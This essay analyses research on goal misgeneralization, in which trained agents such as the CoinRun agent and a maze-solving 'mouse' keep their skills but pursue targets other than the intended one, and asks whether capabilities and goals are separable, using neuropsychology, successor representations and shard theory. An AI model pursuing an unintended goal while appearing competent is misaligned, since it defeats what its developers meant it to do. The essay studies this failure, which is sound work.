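Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on jbkjr's post that even a clear result would apply only to the behaviour observed so far. Arguments about AI risk involve predictions about what a system will do in situations nobody has seen yet, and a good fit to past behaviour doesn't explain why the fit should continue. jbkjr replied that one could require the intentional description to keep predicting well in new situations, but agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

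*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a stricter definition of agency from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when it becomes aware that its decisions affect the world in a different way. If someone swapped the left and right controls in the maze game, an agent in this sense would start pressing the opposite buttons once it noticed. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has no memory, so without retraining it can't notice the swap and would respond to each picture as before. It can pass the behavioural test without showing any sign of meeting this stricter condition.

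### Capability as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task X in a setting Y if someone can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with how long it would take to learn X from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting a language model's prompt or training a network briefly on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing X in Y if it does X well there without any tuning. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope that others will improve on it.

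Let $\mathcal{C}(Y)$ be the set of tasks the model is capable of in setting $Y$, and $\mathcal{G}(Y)$ the set of goals its behaviour is consistent with. A task that needs no tuning is the easiest kind to tune for, so

$$\mathcal{G}(Y) \subseteq \mathcal{C}(Y).$$

If $X^*$ is the intended task, goal misgeneralization occurs when

$$X^* \in \mathcal{C}(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad X^* \notin \mathcal{G}(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad X' \in \mathcal{G}(Y_{\text{test}}) \text{ for some other task } X'.$$

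Goals are therefore a subset of capabilities. Saying that an agent kept its capabilities but pursued the wrong goal means that it already does one task and could soon learn to do another. This is a claim about a single policy and how easily training can change it, so it could be true even if no part of the network stores a goal.

A model can also have several goals in this sense. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with both collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level. On the test levels, where the coin has been moved, it is consistent only with reaching the end. Moving the coin removed one of the tasks the agent did well, but didn't give it a new goal.

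We could find a goal for any behaviour if we had enough freedom in naming tasks. For example, when Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it became very good at staying near the top of the map. They exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal score, but how much this excludes depends on what counts as trivial.

Shah and colleagues apply the idea quite widely. One example is a program trained to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It labelled any picture with snow as a wolf, which they say can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. "Goal" here means little more than the feature that the program's output depends on. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about programs that learn from labelled examples. They say that capability failures are difficult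 to separate from goal failures in such programs, and that reinforcement learning makes a formal distinction possible.

### Did anyone tune the CoinRun agent?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the test setting, while Langosco and colleagues' does not. If an agent always found the corner of the maze but would take as long as an untrained network to learn to find cheese anywhere else, Langosco and colleagues could call this goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Applying the stricter definition to the CoinRun agent would require knowing how quickly it can learn to go for the coin.

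The main CoinRun experiments show what agents learn from more varied levels, but not how fast retraining can change an agent that already runs to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues did retrain such an agent, but they didn't make the comparison with an untrained network that the definition requires. A trained agent may well learn faster, since it can already get past the obstacles, but how much faster has to be measured.

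It's also unclear what should count as quick tuning, which Shah and colleagues call "a thorny question". They avoid it in an example about an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant gives each flight a score,

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\,\phi_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\,\phi_{\text{stops}} + \theta_{\text{night}}\,\phi_{\text{night}},$$

where the $\phi$ terms describe the flight and the $\theta$ terms are weights that the assistant learns from Alice's past choices. It then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are $[-1, -5, -3]$, so she dislikes high prices and night flights but dislikes stops most of all. In both training examples she takes a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. The weights $[1, -5, 2]$ explain these choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights.

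Shah and colleagues count changing the weights directly as quick tuning. The assistant is therefore capable of choosing the most expensive flight, since someone could set the weights to $[1, 0, 0]$. It isn't capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for that. The goal and the skill are separate in this program because the programmer built it that way. The weights are the goal, and the rest of the program works with any weights. In the CoinRun network, no one knows which numbers to change to make it pursue the coin, so retargeting it requires further training, which may change its skills as well.

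### Do capabilities and goals match dynamics and reward?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". The dynamics are the rules for what happens after each action. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, these are two separate functions, and both determine the best action in a state $s$:

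$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $V^*(s')$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards. A planner like the one Ngo and colleagues describe would represent $p$ and $R$ separately, but a policy only has to output the best action, and many combinations of dynamics and reward have the same best action. An agent can therefore choose well without understanding the dynamics and the reward separately.

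The correspondence also fits some of the experiments poorly. Langosco and colleagues say in their introduction that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". If that is what went wrong, the agent's failure to collect the coin is partly a failure of perception, which we would normally call a lack of capability. Similarly, flipping an agent's view upside down destroyed its competence, even though the flip changed neither the dynamics nor the reward.

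In keys and chests, the agent that gathers too many keys may have the wrong idea of what earns reward. It may also have failed to learn a fact about the dynamics, that each chest uses up only one key. The agent that tries to reach the keys displayed in its inventory seems to have misunderstood the dynamics too, since it can't pick those keys up. Overcutting in Tree Gridworld raises the same problem, since the rate at which trees grow back is part of the dynamics.

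Zhao (2025) raises a different objection in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis about agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves. Such an agent has a component that generates possible future states, and it then chooses one to aim for. Zhao argues that "evaluating a proposed target requires capability generalization", because the agent has to know whether it could reach the target and how. Let $D_\pi(s, g)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s$ to target $g$. The chance of reaching the target within $\tau$ steps (here $\tau$ is a time limit, not a trajectory) is

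$$p\bigl(D_\pi(s,g) \leq \tau\bigr) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} p\bigl(D_\pi(s,g) = t\bigr).$$

This formula includes the policy $\pi$, so a target that is sensible for a skilled agent may be a bad choice for a clumsy one.

Zhao tested planning agents in a grid game where the player must find both a sword and a shield before approaching a monster. The player can't drop either item, so picking one up makes some states unreachable. About 3% of the targets that one agent's generator proposed were states that can't exist in the game, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Zhao then added a component that learned to estimate whether targets were reachable. With this component, the agent chose impossible targets less often and did better on new levels. Zhao says rejecting bad targets reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization.

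The objection applies most directly to agents that generate explicit targets, which the CoinRun agent was not designed to do. The targets in Zhao's experiments are also steps toward defeating the monster, and the reward for defeating it stays the same throughout. A defender of separability could therefore say that an agent's final goal is distinct from its skills, even if its choice of intermediate targets is not. But an observer sees only where the agent goes, and a planning agent might walk past a coin either because the coin isn't its goal or because it wrongly estimated that it couldn't reach the coin.

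## What separable could mean, and whether the behaviour shows it

Someone who watches an agent walk past a coin can describe its skill and its goal without knowing whether the network contains anything that corresponds to either. Writers who call capabilities and goals separable may be making any of five claims:

- Separate scoring: researchers can measure an agent's skill and its success at the intended goal with different scores.
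- Different generalization: after a distribution shift, one of these scores can fall while the other holds up.
- Selective training: a change in training can alter what the agent goes for and leave its skill much as it was.
- Separate storage: the skill and the goal depend on different parts of the network.
- Retargetability: the same skill would serve a new goal if someone changed only the goal.

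The experiments directly support separate scoring and different generalization. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths separately from missed coins, and when they moved the coin, agents that could still get across a level ran past it. The experiments with more varied training levels give some support to selective training. Behaviour alone can't show where a network stores anything, because that requires work inside the network, such as editing its activity and watching where the agent then goes. Nobody tested retargetability, unless we count the brief retraining by Armstrong and colleagues, which didn't include an untrained network for comparison.

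These claims are easy to confuse because the word "separable" covers them all. But a teacher can mark spelling and punctuation separately and find that only a pupil's spelling gets worse under exam pressure. The teacher learns nothing from this about where the pupil's brain stores the two.

Even the scores are less independent than they look. Leaving aside coins that an agent hits by accident,

$$P(\text{gets the coin}) = P(\text{goes for it}) \times P(\text{gets there alive} \mid \text{goes for it}).$$

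A low coin count could come from the agent's capabilities or from its goal. An agent that reached the end of the level survived the route it took, but it might have died trying to reach a coin in an awkward place.

### From the wrong target to separability

The step from "competent at the wrong target" to "separable" is really several steps, which writers tend to run together. Spelled out, the argument looks something like this:

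1. On the changed levels, the agent still acts skilfully.
2. Its behaviour there is aimed at something other than the intended goal.
3. So the agent's skill carried over to the changed levels and its goal did not.
4. If one thing carries over and another does not, they are distinct parts of the agent.
5. Distinct parts can be recombined, so the same skill could serve a different goal.

The conclusion is that the agent's capabilities and goals are separable, in the sense of retargetable.

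Premise 1 is well supported, particularly for the mouse in the maze, as long as "skilfully" refers to skill at things the experimenters did not change.

Premise 2 needs more care, because many goals fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to work out an agent's reward by watching its behaviour. They borrow Amin and Singh's distinction between two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards can't be distinguished by watching behaviour, because the same moves are always best under each of them. For example, the best way to play is the same whether a coin is worth 10 points or 20. Other rewards make different moves best in some situations, but the agent hasn't yet been in one of those situations. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the wall are like this, and moving the coin creates a situation where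 they differ.

The test therefore rules out one goal, but it leaves others standing, and it doesn't address how the network produces the behaviour.

The trouble with premise 3 is that the agent's policy was the same function before and during the test. The agent moved right in both training and testing, so its tendency to go right carried over just as well as its jumping did. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent's skill at solving levels generalizes, but that "its goal of collecting coins does not", which makes it sound as though the agent once had that goal and lost it. By their own account, it had probably learned to move right all along. If so, only the match between the agent's target and the designers' goal failed to carry over, and that match is not part of the agent.

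This doesn't make goal misgeneralization any less real. Langosco and colleagues argue that it is a natural category of failure because it has its own causes and creates its own problems. But a failure can be distinctive even if the system that fails doesn't have two separate components, so a defender of separability needs a different version of premise 3. The obvious revision is that training determined the agent's skill but not its target, so the same levels could have produced an agent that jumps equally well and goes for the coin. This is a claim about what training could have produced, so establishing it requires comparing agents with different training, not just observing one agent run past a coin.

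### Dissociations in a single network

Premise 4, that two things which fare differently must be distinct parts, has a long history in neuropsychology, where researchers try to infer how the mind is organised from what people can no longer do after brain damage. Bullinaria reviews this reasoning in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, and two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation.

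In a classic case from research on reading, one patient, KT, could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words (those not pronounced as they are spelled). Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers inferred that the brain has two systems for reading, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words, and that each patient had lost one of them.

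The CoinRun result resembles a single dissociation, which is weaker evidence of separate systems than a double dissociation. One task may survive damage because it was easier or better practised, even if a single system handles both. Bullinaria demonstrates this with a small neural network, which he trained on some items that followed a consistent rule and others that were arbitrary. When he removed connections at random, the network lost the arbitrary items first, although it had no separate part for them. Items that a network learns early and thoroughly end up further from the point at which it makes an error, so it takes more damage to disrupt them.

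A similar explanation could apply to CoinRun. Jumping over gaps helped the agent on level after level, but responding to the coin brought no extra reward, because running right already led to it. We would therefore expect an undivided network to learn to jump well but to learn only a poor response to the coin, or none.

The comparison with brain damage is imperfect in a way that further weakens premise 4. A neuropsychologist gives the same test to a changed brain, whereas Langosco and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the test. When damage to one part of a brain ruins one ability and spares another, that is at least some evidence about what that part does. Moving the coin can show that the agent's success at collecting coins depended on where the coin was and that its success at jumping didn't, but it provides little evidence about which parts of the network either depends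 on.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, argues that a double dissociation needn't mean that a system has separable components. He studied a network that has no separable components for different kinds of word. As Bullinaria describes it, the network learned to read 40 words by translating patterns of letters first into features of meaning and then into sounds. A set of "clean-up" units helped it settle on the right meaning. Removing connections on the path from letters to meaning mostly harmed its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed its reading of concrete words.

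This matches a pair of real patients, one of whom read abstract words better than concrete words (55% against 36%), while the other read concrete words better (67% against 13%). But the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, rather than keeping them in different places. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up units helped more with them, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

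In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argued that these were the extreme cases in an ordinary bell curve of performance. Someone who selects the most striking patients will find opposite patterns by chance. This concern applies less to the main goal misgeneralization results, which Langosco and colleagues found consistently across several training runs.

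Bullinaria disputes how widely such counterexamples apply. He and Chater found that convincing double dissociations could appear in small networks, where a single unit may matter a great deal. As the networks got larger and spread the work over more units, only single dissociations remained. He thinks Plaut's result is compatible with this because one could reasonably call the two damaged places modules, though he would prefer everyone to stop using the word "module".

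Neither side of this dispute supports premise 4, because both agree that a single dissociation can occur in a network without separate parts. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence.

The other half of a double dissociation would also be hard to find in these games. That would be an agent whose goal carries over while its skill fails, such as one that keeps heading for coins but dies on a new kind of obstacle. An observer might recognise such an agent from its attempts, but once an agent is really incompetent, its movements no longer reveal what it is trying to do. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and nobody could tell whether it still had the goal of visiting the spheres in the right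 order.

### What a small change in training adds

Defenders of separability have a better argument than the single dissociation, in which skill survived when the coin moved. They can point to what happens when researchers change a small part of the training data. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just a small share of levels were much more likely to go for the coin. They must also have kept enough skill to reach it, since that requires crossing the gaps in the level.

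This is stronger evidence because the two sets of agents had the same kind of network, the same training algorithm and almost the same levels, which gives us some grounds for saying that the difference in data changed the target. It also shows that the network could learn to go for the coin, so the original agents did not fail simply because the task was too hard. Finally, it supplies the comparison that the repaired premise 3 needed, by showing that similar levels can produce similar skills with different targets.

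Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent on each mix of levels, and didn't give a new target to an agent that already ran to the wall. Their result therefore supports selective training as a claim about what different training runs produce, but leaves open whether an agent that already runs right could use its existing skill to pursue a different target. When Brown and Young gave maze agents a second round of training on a new object, features of the first object still attracted them, so the new target did not fully replace the old one.

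Selective training does not imply separate storage either. McClelland and Lupyan demonstrate this in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* with a network that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. The same connections handled both regular verbs, such as "like", and irregular verbs, and after normal training the network got all of them right.

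They then trained the network on examples that left out the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the endings on words like "liked". The results below also include a version of the network with 80% of its connections removed before training.

| Training condition | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| Most connections missing | 75% | 22% |
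| Regular ending often missing from the data | 38% | 97% |

The altered data ruined the regular verbs and left the exceptions almost untouched. An observer who saw only these scores could easily conclude that the network had one part for rules and another for exceptions, and would be wrong. (McClelland and Lupyan don't claim that the simulation is an adequate model of real children, whose hearing problems would affect some exceptions too.)

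An example from Bullinaria shows how a single network can change this selectively. He looked at how extra practice on one word affected a partly trained reading network's pronunciation of "tint". Practice on "dint" improved it, since the two words need similar changes to the connections. Practice on "pint" made it worse, because that word needs a different vowel. Practice on "comb" had little effect. Practice on the made-up word "wint" also had little effect, despite its similarity to "tint", because the network already pronounced "wint" almost perfectly. With hardly any error left to correct, the practice barely changed the connections.

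Something similar may happen in CoinRun. Once an agent jumps gaps reliably, its jumps turn out about as well as its critic predicts, so the training algorithm changes them little. Running past a coin and getting no reward is worse than the critic predicted, so the algorithm makes the moves that led to it less likely. Most of the change would then affect what the agent does around coins, even if its responses to coins and to gaps share every layer of the network. If so, a defender of the heuristics reading can accept that training selectively changes the target and still hold that the extra levels only taught the agent another context-bound heuristic, moving towards a coin when one is in view.

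The evidence from selective change is still useful because it gives developers a reason to think that better data can fix a wrong target without retraining the skills from scratch. The maze agents needed much more of this data than the CoinRun agents did, however. To show retargetability as well, a study would have to demonstrate that a trained agent's skill can serve a goal the agent has not practised.

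### Three agents in a corridor

A small example shows why the coin test can't establish retargetability. Five squares, A to E, lie in a row, and a side room, S, opens off C. An agent starts at A and can move between neighbouring squares. The episode ends when it reaches E or S. The coin is at E in training and at S in testing. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

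One agent follows the fixed rule "go right". A second agent is a planner with a map of the squares and a target, E. It looks ahead along every possible route to find the best one.

The third uses a successor representation, a method that Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, illustrated with a navigation task. The agent keeps a table of how often it expects to visit each square in future if it goes on behaving as it has so far, with later visits counting for less. To find out how good a square is, it multiplies each expected visit by a weight for the reward at that square, and adds up the results:

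$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right], \qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\,w(s').$$

Here $M^\pi(s,s')$ is the table's entry for visits to $s'$ when the agent starts from $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. $\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is at $s'$ after $t$ steps and 0 otherwise, and $w(s')$ is the reward weight.

Suppose this agent learned its table while running right from A to E. The row for A has 1 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.81 for C, 0.729 for D and 0.6561 for E. The entry for S is 0 because the agent never went there. With a reward weight of 1 on E and 0 everywhere else, the value is 0.6561 at A, 0.729 at B, and so on up to 1 at E. At each step the agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value, so it runs to E.

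If the coin is moved to S and nothing else changes, the fixed rule still leads right, the planner still has E as its target, and the successor agent still has its reward weight on E. All three run past the side room to the end of the corridor, so the coin test gives the same result for each.

They come apart when someone writes in S as the goal. The fixed rule contains no goal to change. One could add an exception that turns the agent aside at C, but this means working out the new route on the agent's behalf. In the planner, one replaces E with S. In the successor agent, one moves the reward weight from E to S. The values then look like this:

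| Square | Both agents, goal E | Successor table, goal S | Planner, goal S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.656 | 0 | 0.729 |
| B | 0.729 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The planner's values increase towards S, and it goes there. The successor agent's values are 0 for every square in the table, because they still count visits under its old policy, which never entered S. S itself has a value of 1, since an agent that starts there is already visiting it. With one step of lookahead, the agent can therefore find S from C, but from A or B all its moves have the same value.

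An observer could easily miss this failure. If the successor agent breaks ties by moving right, it will move from A to C, notice S and turn in, just as the planner does. A better test is to start both agents at D and place a smaller reward of 0.5 at E. The planner compares 0.5 at E with 0.9 at C and turns back. The successor agent values C at only $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.405$, so it goes to E.

The successor agent also shows that storing a goal separately from knowledge does not guarantee that the agent can be retargeted. Its knowledge of the corridor is in the table and its goal is in the weights, so anyone can change the weights without changing the table. But the table also records where the agent would go when pursuing its old goal, which limits its use for a new one.

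How far the agent can be retargeted depends on what it did while it was learning. If it had built the table while moving to neighbouring squares uniformly at random, then with S as the goal the values would be 0.32 at A, 0.36 at B, 0.47 at C and 0.21 at D, and the agent would reach S from any of those squares. This agent has the same design as the earlier one and behaves the same way in the original coin test, running to E when the weight is on E, but it can be retargeted and the earlier one mostly can't.

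Nobody has established which of these agents the CoinRun network most resembles, or whether it resembles any of them. It learned without a built-in model of the game, but it might still plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found internal plans that steer the moves of a similarly trained agent in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

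### Testing for retargetable skill

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat that runs straight to the food in a maze may have learned either the maze's layout or a sequence of turns. Edward Tolman's experiments distinguished these possibilities by changing one thing about the maze and seeing whether the rat adjusted at once.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated Tolman's tests on a grid. In a reward-revaluation test, the value of a place changes. The simulated agent first explores a maze at random with no reward in it. The researchers then put it down repeatedly at one spot, where it receives a reward, without letting it walk there from anywhere else. Finally, they return it to the start, and it passes if it takes the shortest path to the reward on its first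 attempt.

A transition-revaluation test changes which places lead to which. After the agent has learned the way to a reward, the researchers block that path. They let the agent discover the barrier from the adjacent square, then return it to the start and check whether it immediately takes a detour.

In both tests the agent learns about the change only where it happened. It never practises the new route from the starting point, so a good first attempt means it has combined the new information with something it already knew. A full planner passes both tests, while an agent that has stored only the long-run value of each square fails both.

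The successor agent passes the reward test, because its table came from random exploration and only the weights need to change. It fails the detour. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its table by the rule

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\mathbf{1}_s$ counts the current visit to $s$. This changes only the row for the square the agent has just left. Discovering the barrier corrects the row next to it, while the rows for squares near the start still predict that the agent will get through.

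Russek and colleagues also tried an agent that learns the individual links between squares and recalculates the whole table before each decision. It handled the detour. But its calculation used

$$T^\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad M^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1},$$

where $P$ is the agent's knowledge of what each action leads to, $\pi$ is its record of which actions it used to take, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The agent's knowledge of the maze therefore reached its decisions only in combination with its old habits.

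To expose this, the researchers trained the agent to fetch a reward in one place and then put a larger one off its usual path. Though the agent had learned about the larger reward, it kept heading for the smaller one, as the successor agent does when it starts at D in the corridor. Full planning finds the larger reward. Another version of the agent also found it after replaying 10,000 remembered moves between learning about the reward and being tested, each time updating its table as if it had chosen the best next action. The researchers report that no parameter settings allow an algorithm to pass a test that it fails in their simulations.

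People are somewhere in between. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, showed participants two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards. In some games they then swapped the rewards, and in others they swapped which final picture followed which middle picture. Either change reversed which sequence was better. Participants saw the change only from the middle pictures onwards, and then rated which starting picture they preferred.

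A planner should adjust equally well to both changes, but an agent that relied purely on a successor table should adjust only to the swapped rewards. The 58 participants adjusted to both, but more to the swapped rewards. They also took longer to answer after the links changed. Momennejad and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that mixed planning with a successor representation, but not with either method alone.

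Perhaps people plan in both cases and are just slower to learn new links than new rewards. A second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle, helps rule this out. In one condition, only a reward changed, but the change made a different action best partway along the route. People who plan and learn rewards easily should have coped well with this. But fewer participants switched to the better first move than after an ordinary change in reward, and about as many as after a change in links. The rival explanation still gets attention, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as links.

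Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) say in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much evidence supports successor representations in people and animals, but that it is unknown how they acquire these representations. If people mix the two methods, human skill is partly retargetable and partly tied to old habits, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's skill to be entirely one or the other.

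Langosco and colleagues gave the agent no chance to learn about a new goal before testing it, so the coin test is not a revaluation test. A closer equivalent would use the mouse that goes to the corner of the maze. Researchers could place it next to the cheese in many mazes and reward it for taking the last step, without letting it practise a longer route to cheese. They could then stop training and start it on the far side of a new maze. If it found its way to the cheese at once, it could use its skill at finding routes to the corner to reach another target. If it went for the cheese only from a neighbouring square, it would resemble the successor agent that finds S only from C.

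Such a test would need some controls. The extra practice changes the network's connections, so the researchers would have to check that the mouse could still find its way to the corner when rewarded for doing so. They would also have to give the same practice to an untrained network, in case learning to take the last step is enough to produce some success from further away.

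## Whether the wrong goal is a single goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes, and found that no single target accounted for where it went. During this mouse's training, the cheese was on a random open square in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze, rather than always in the corner. In new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Most descriptions of goal misgeneralization instead give the agent one wrong goal, such as reaching the corner.

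### Predicting where the mouse goes

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route from the mouse's starting point to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together for a while and then fork. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes. They discarded the mazes with the cheese in the training region and those without a fork, where the mouse doesn't have to choose. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Some of the other runs ended at neither the cheese nor the corner.

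The researchers then tried to predict from each maze's layout whether the mouse would get the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three measurements had stable effects: the straight-line distance $r$ from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps $d$ from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance $e$ from the fork to the cheese. The fitted formula was

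$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{1-P(\text{cheese})} = 1.355 - 1.405\,r - 0.577\,d - 0.516\,e.$$

The researchers had little confidence in the sizes of these weights, but the weights were consistently negative, meaning the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of the three distances was greater. The table gives the prediction accuracy on mazes not used for fitting.

| Measurements used | Correct predictions |
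|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| All except fork to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the mouse has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. But an agent with completely fixed values could be just as predictable. Suppose a mouse values the cheese at $C$ and the corner at $K$, and each step of delay multiplies a value by $\gamma$. At a fork $d$ steps from the cheese and $k$ steps from the corner, it should go for the cheese when

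$$\gamma^{d} C > \gamma^{k} K, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d - k < \frac{\ln (C/K)}{\ln (1/\gamma)}.$$

With $C = 1$, $K = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about −6.6, so the mouse goes to the cheese only when it is at least seven steps nearer than the corner. The mouse would therefore visit the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, even though its values never change.

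The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because the inequality contains only step counts. If the cheese is two squares away behind a wall and the route to it takes ten steps, a mouse following the inequality should treat it like cheese ten steps away down an open corridor. The real mouse seems more strongly drawn to the cheese behind the wall. Mini and colleagues describe its pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by seeing cheese nearby.

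The evidence for this effect is rather weak. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese closely tracks the number of steps (correlation 0.886), and leaving the distance out lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The researchers also fitted the formula to 13 networks, including this one, trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The weight on this distance was negative in nine of them, zero in three and positive in one. In a second batch of 10,000 runs with the original mouse, leaving the distance out made no difference.

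The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is a bigger problem for the simple account. A mouse choosing between two prizes of fixed value should care how long the route to each one is, but it has no further reason to care how close together they look. Yet leaving this distance out lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and its weight was negative in all 13 networks. Taken alone, it also predicts the outcome better than the number of steps between the same two squares (77.3% against 73.2%).

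Some of these effects could come from limits in the mouse's skill. Its moves are partly random, so a longer route gives it more chances to take a wrong turn, and a run that misses the cheese may be a failed attempt to get it. To check this, the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, so later mistakes can't be the whole explanation. But the network may be worse at working out long routes, which would be a limit on its capabilities.

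### What a more complicated goal could explain

A single goal could still fit if it were less simple. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two of the researchers on the maze study, suggest a mouse that gains some value on every turn from being close to the corner, and extra value on every turn it shares a square with the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Ignoring what it gains on the way, the value of going to a square $x$ and staying there is

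$$V(x) = \frac{\gamma^{d(x)}}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl[f(r(x)) + C\cdot\mathbf{1}(x \text{ has the cheese})\bigr],$$

where $d(x)$ is the number of steps to $x$, $r(x)$ is its straight-line distance from the corner, and $f$ is larger when $r(x)$ is smaller. Cheese near the corner is now worth more than cheese far from it, and cheese a few steps away is worth more than cheese many steps away. That covers the two best-supported effects with one unchanging set of values. It doesn't cover the weaker effect of straight-line distance from the fork, and Grietzer and Turner doubt that such a formula would match the mouse's behaviour in detail.

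For any policy that makes a definite move in each situation, we can write a formula that gives a reward of 1 for that move and 0 for any other. This "goal" adds nothing to the list of moves it was copied from. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether researchers watch a system's behaviour or probe its internal states. Even if they are wrong, whether the mouse has one odd goal or two ordinary ones depends partly on how complicated a goal we are willing to allow.

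The fork statistics also record only one choice per maze, so they can't show whether the mouse's priorities stay the same as it moves around. If it would prefer the corner from one square and the cheese from the next, for reasons unrelated to the lengths of the routes, no fixed set of values would describe it well. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the mouse is inconsistent in this way but don't claim to have shown it.

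### Shard theory

Turner proposed the maze project after he and Quintin Pope had developed a theory that leads one to expect mixed goals. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, the theory treats human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called shards. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

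The LessWrong forum's entry on *shard theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that steers behaviour when certain inputs are present. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, explains how a learner would acquire many shards. When a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, a crude mechanism in the brain strengthens whatever computations were active shortly beforehand. One may have been reaching for a red disc, and another may have been crying, which brought the lollipop close enough to grab. Computations that keep leading to reward grow stronger, while those that were active by accident mostly fade. After enough training, the learner has tendencies tied to many proxies for reward. Udell contrasts this with the idea that training instils a single proxy chosen at random.

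In the training mazes, moving towards the cheese led to reward when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the top right. Shard theory would therefore predict that the mouse's tendency to seek cheese is strongest in those conditions and weakens gradually as mazes differ from them, and that the mouse has a separate tendency to go to the top right. The regression results fit this well. Shard theory is a version of the heuristics reading, though in shard theory a large shard can become quite sophisticated, with its own model of the world.

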